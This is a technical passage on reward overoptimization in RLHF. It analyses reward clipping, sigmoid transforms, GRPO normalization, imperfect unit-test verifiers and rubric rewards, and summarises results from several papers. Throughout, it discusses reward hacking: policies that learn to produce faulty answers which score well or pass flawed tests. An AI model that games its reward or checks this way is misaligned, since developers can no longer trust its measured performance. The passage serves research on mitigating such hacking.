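The earlier example of a proxy that is perfect except for a fault in one answer in a million shows how long the delay can be. The table gives the ideal policy when the reward is σ(U), calculated by approximating the integrals.

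| β | KL (nats) | Share of faulty answers | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | under 0.01% | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 6.2 | 1.6% | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 8.8 | 19% | 3.2 |
| 0.002 | 13.4 | 93% | 0.3 |
| 0.001 | 13.8 | 99.8% | 0.01 |

Squashing helps a great deal at moderate divergences. With raw scores and a divergence budget of 10 nats, the ideal policy gained only 0.015. But even with squashing, the gain almost disappears at β = 0.001, although no reward exceeds 1.

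### Why hard clipping is different

Clipping the proxy reward U at a cap c gives every answer with U ≥ c the same reward. As β falls, the ideal policy comes to give only these answers, in the same proportions as the base policy, so its average true value approaches E[V | U ≥ c]. Best-of-n approaches the same value as n grows, if it breaks ties at random.

With the fault described above, capping the reward at 3 keeps the average true value at 3.3 however small β becomes. A cap at 6 fails because only one ordinary answer in a billion scores that high, so nearly all the answers tied at the cap are faulty and the average true value is 0.006.

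The best cap is therefore the same as the best threshold, and finding it requires the same knowledge of the errors. In the earlier case of a uniform true value with power-law error, a cap at the score that one answer in 1,000 exceeds would keep the average true value at 0.999. With a sigmoid, the average would eventually fall back to 0.5 in exact arithmetic. In practice, single-precision arithmetic rounds the sigmoid of any number above about 17 to exactly 1, so a sigmoid also creates ties.

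Ties are a drawback when there is no KL penalty, because every mixture of capped answers gets the same reward, even a mixture of only the worst ones.

### Experiments with transformed rewards

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derive the log-sigmoid from a definition of the goal. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer, and they want the policy to reweight answers by their probability of being good. Under the standard model of preferences, that probability is σ(U − r), so the reward should be its logarithm.

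Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. At β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first's by 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies it by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart.

The experiments used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful or harmless. The reference for helpfulness was usually the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. Two separate evaluators judged the results, and the transformed reward did better than the original reward at every KL divergence. The policies trained with it also relied less on two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

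The method worked only when it combined a log-sigmoid with a separate reference score for each prompt. Subtracting the reference scores alone leaves the ideal policy unchanged, and using the log-sigmoid with the same reference for every prompt made results worse. If the reference is too low for a prompt, the reward levels off before the answers are good. Wang and colleagues also needed a weaker KL penalty to reach the same divergence, so adding the transform while keeping β fixed reduces optimization as well as changing the reward.

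The log-sigmoid also helps when a developer adds two rewards. Suppose one answer beats both the helpfulness and harmlessness references 90% of the time, and another beats them 45% and 99% of the time, respectively. Their raw scores add up to the same total. With the transform, the balanced answer becomes 1.8 times as likely relative to the other. The transform improved best-of-n when two rewards were added, which it could not have done with a single reward.

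Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several reward transforms on Gemma2-2B in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off, and they propose a sigmoid centred on the scores of reference answers. The table gives results after one pass through the training data. The win rate is against the model before PPO, adjusted for length, and MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10.

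| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before PPO) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardized by running mean and spread | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The clipping that failed used limits that follow the running mean, so they can rise along with the scores. Its failure is therefore not good evidence against fixed caps. In a separate test with a fixed cap, lowering the cap reduced the proxy score and raised the win rate.

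The comparison also depends on when training stops. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid improves a run's best checkpoint very little and mainly keeps the policy good for longer. The sigmoid prevented a collapse or a decline in two of three other base models. The third, Qwen3-4B, did not collapse with either reward.

Heavy-tailed error may have little to do with these results. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. Fu and colleagues think much of the sigmoid's benefit comes from avoiding this instability, because the sigmoid helped less under GRPO, which has no critic. But GRPO also limits rewards, by a different method.

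### Group normalization

GRPO draws a group of G answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. No standardized score can exceed √(G − 1), however large the raw rewards are. With 16 answers, the limit is √15, or about 3.9.

To see why, let a be one of the G standardized scores. The scores sum to zero, so the other G − 1 sum to −a, and their squares sum to at least a²/(G − 1). The squares of all G scores sum to G, so a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G, which gives a² ≤ G − 1.

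The exact limit depends on how the software calculates the standard deviation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which lowers the limit to (G − 1)/√G, or 3.75 for a group of 16 answers. Group size matters more. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes an agent whose software pooled the rewards from every step of four attempts, about 200 in all, which raised the limit to about 14.

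An extreme reward still does harm, because it shrinks the differences between the other answers' standardized scores. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that these differences go to zero as the extreme reward goes to infinity. Suppose 15 answers have rewards between 0 and 1, and a faulty 16th answer gets 1,000. The standard deviation is about 242, so the standardized scores of the best and worst of the 15 differ by at most about 0.004. The model learns to copy the fault and almost nothing else from that group.

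Replacing the mean with a more robust centre, such as the median, does not solve this problem. Li and colleagues show that either the extreme answer's score is still unlimited or it still squeezes the other answers' scores together. They therefore compress large deviations before computing the standard deviation, and report better results than an existing group-based method on math, summarization and tool use.

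Normalization can also magnify trivial differences. If seven answers in a group of eight have the same reward and the eighth has a higher one, the eighth gets a standardized score of 2.47, however small the difference. One correct answer among seven failures gets the same score in *Many Right Answers*. If all the rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the group, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes for groups in which every answer is correct. A low cap would produce many groups like this.

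Limiting the size of each update does not limit how far the policy moves over the whole of training. If m of 16 answers share the same huge error, each of them gets a standardized score of about √((16 − m)/m). The score is 3.9 for one faulty answer, 1.7 for four and 1 for eight. It stays positive until all 16 are faulty, so any group with both faulty and non-faulty answers still pushes the policy further towards the fault.

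### Pass/fail checks

The strictest cap leaves only two rewards, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Unit tests for code and checks of final answers in mathematics work this way. Their errors cannot be large, but wrong answers sometimes pass.

Suppose a check passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 20% of a model's answers are right, then out of every 100 answers, 20 right ones and 4 wrong ones pass, so 83% of passing answers are right. If only 1% of the model's answers are right, that share falls to 17%.

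Resampling until an answer passes cannot change these figures, because each new answer that passes is right with the same probability. On any one problem, the gain from resampling against a fixed check levels off and never shrinks, unlike the gain from best-of-n with a heavy-tailed error.

More attempts can still do harm when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose the model's success rate is 20% on half of the problems and 1% on the rest. With one attempt per problem, 70% of the answers that pass are right. With unlimited attempts, only 50% are, because every hard problem eventually gets a passing answer, usually a wrong one. If a wrong answer that passes does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is seven attempts.

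Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on two sets of programming problems. They used each problem's original unit tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to judge whether a solution was actually correct. In one case, a function meant to return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

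Stroebl and colleagues tested only code, with checks written by people. Among programs that passed the checks, those from weaker models were wrong more often, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit on attempts was at most five for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested. But the best limit varied widely, and for some models it was much higher when the penalty was small.

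### Training on imperfect checks

Resampling doesn't change the model, so the share of its wrong answers that pass stays at 5%. Training can raise that share by making the model produce more of the wrong answers that pass.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first considers a verifier that makes random mistakes. Let a be the chance that a wrong answer passes and b the chance that a right one fails. The average reward is then a for a wrong answer and 1 − b for a right one. The gap between them, 1 − a − b, is smaller than the gap of 1 under a perfect verifier, but training still favors right answers as long as a + b is below 1.

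Mistakes that depend on an answer's content are more dangerous. Suppose the check rejects a tenth of right answers at random but always passes one rare kind of wrong answer. Right answers then earn 0.9 on average, while these wrong answers earn 1. With a small enough β, the ideal policy gives almost only wrong answers. True value falls below its starting level even though the error is bounded, much as it did when the empty answers fooled language-model judges.

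Cai and colleagues correct for random mistakes by adjusting each reward for a and b, or by reweighting the updates using b alone. On math problems, both methods did better than uncorrected training and nearly as well as training with a perfect check. The correction had to be applied after group normalization, which would otherwise have cancelled it. The methods also helped when mistakes were not purely random, but Cai and colleagues do not claim to remove all the bias in that case.

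Checkers can also reject many correct answers. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers a rule-based checker rejected were correct.

### Errors among the best answers

Rubrics fall between a pass/fail check and a reward model. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion on a list, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that what matters for such rewards is how well they rank the very best answers.

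Their theory assumes that true value is uniform between 0 and 1, and that the proxy rearranges answers without changing the overall distribution of scores. The KL divergence at a given β is then the same for every proxy, so only the ranking matters. With s for the proxy score and v(s) for the true value of answers with that score, the ideal policy's average true value is

∫ v(s) exp(s/β) ds / ∫ exp(s/β) ds

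The exponential gives the most weight to the highest scores, so a proxy that ranks only the top tenth correctly comes close to the best possible result at moderate divergence.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also write that performance collapses if the proxy gets the top answers wrong. In their model, whether it collapses depends on how many answers the proxy gets wrong. If the proxy reverses the order of the top tenth, the average true value in their formula peaks at about 0.925 and then falls only to 0.9, because even the worst answer in the top tenth is very good. Reversing the top half lowers the average to 0.5. Performance collapses only if poor answers get top proxy scores, as with the heavy-tailed errors in Theorem 5.

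In their experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and refined them by comparing pairs of strong answers and adding criteria that distinguished one answer from the other. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. The table shows the trained model's win rate against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Rubric | General | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
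| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four diverse pairs of great answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained on the first three kinds of rubric peaked early and declined rapidly. The last kind delayed the decline but did not prevent it. This is direct evidence that a reward between 0 and 1 can still be overoptimized.

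Ties are part of the problem. When both answers in a pair came from the stronger Qwen3-8B, the original rubrics scored the better one higher only 40% of the time, counting ties as failures. The final rubrics reached 48%. A version refined with four less diverse pairs reached 49% but produced slightly worse policies, so accuracy among the best answers does not fully explain policy quality.

### A cap set by other reward models

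A fixed cap treats every high score with the same suspicion. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) instead lowers a score according to how uncertain it is. Given a distribution of possible rewards R for an answer, such as the scores of several reward models, the paper proposes the effective reward

−β · log E[exp(−R/β)]

This is the lowest average reward that an adversary could produce by changing the distribution, when a penalty of β per nat of change is added to the average. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β). It approaches the mean as β goes to infinity and the lowest possible reward as β goes to zero.

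With K reward models, the effective reward is at most β · log K above the lowest score. Suppose nine models give an answer 1 point and the tenth gives it 1,000. The plain average is 100.9, but the effective reward at β = 1 is 1.1, because the nine low scores in effect cap the tenth. An error that all ten models share is not reduced.

The formula for normal distributions works badly here. The variance of the ten scores is about 90,000, so the formula gives an effective reward of about −45,000, although no model scored the answer below 1. The exact formula also works only if the average of exp(−R/β) is finite. If the possible rewards have a heavy lower tail, that average is infinite and the effective reward is minus infinity.

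The paper also derives an optimistic version, β · log E[exp(R/β)], which raises the reward for uncertain answers. A heavy upper tail makes this version infinite at every β, so it would bring back the problem that a cap removes.

### When the extreme values are real

Capping a reward does little harm if very high scores are nearly always errors, or if true value has a natural limit, as the correctness of a proof does. But if true value is itself heavy-tailed, a cap removes a lot of useful information. In stock trading, for example, a few large gains or losses can decide whether a strategy makes money.

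Suppose one strategy earns 3 every time. Another earns more than x with probability 1/x^1.2, for x above 1, and averages 6. If the developer caps profits at 10, the second strategy appears to average only 2.8, and training favors the first.

Capping does more harm when it hides losses. A strategy that earns 1 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses 5,000 on the other day loses about 4 a day on average. If the developer clips both gains and losses at 10, the strategy appears to earn about 0.99 a day. A sigmoid would hide the loss in the same way, but a log-sigmoid would not, because it stays almost linear for very low scores. It would still flatten the gains.

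A developer can check trading profits against an account, which isn't possible with a reward model's scores. The developer could use the cap to decide which results to check, then restore the full value of those that prove real. This would preserve large gains without rewarding a fault in the trading simulator, but it works only where there is a check the optimizer cannot exploit.
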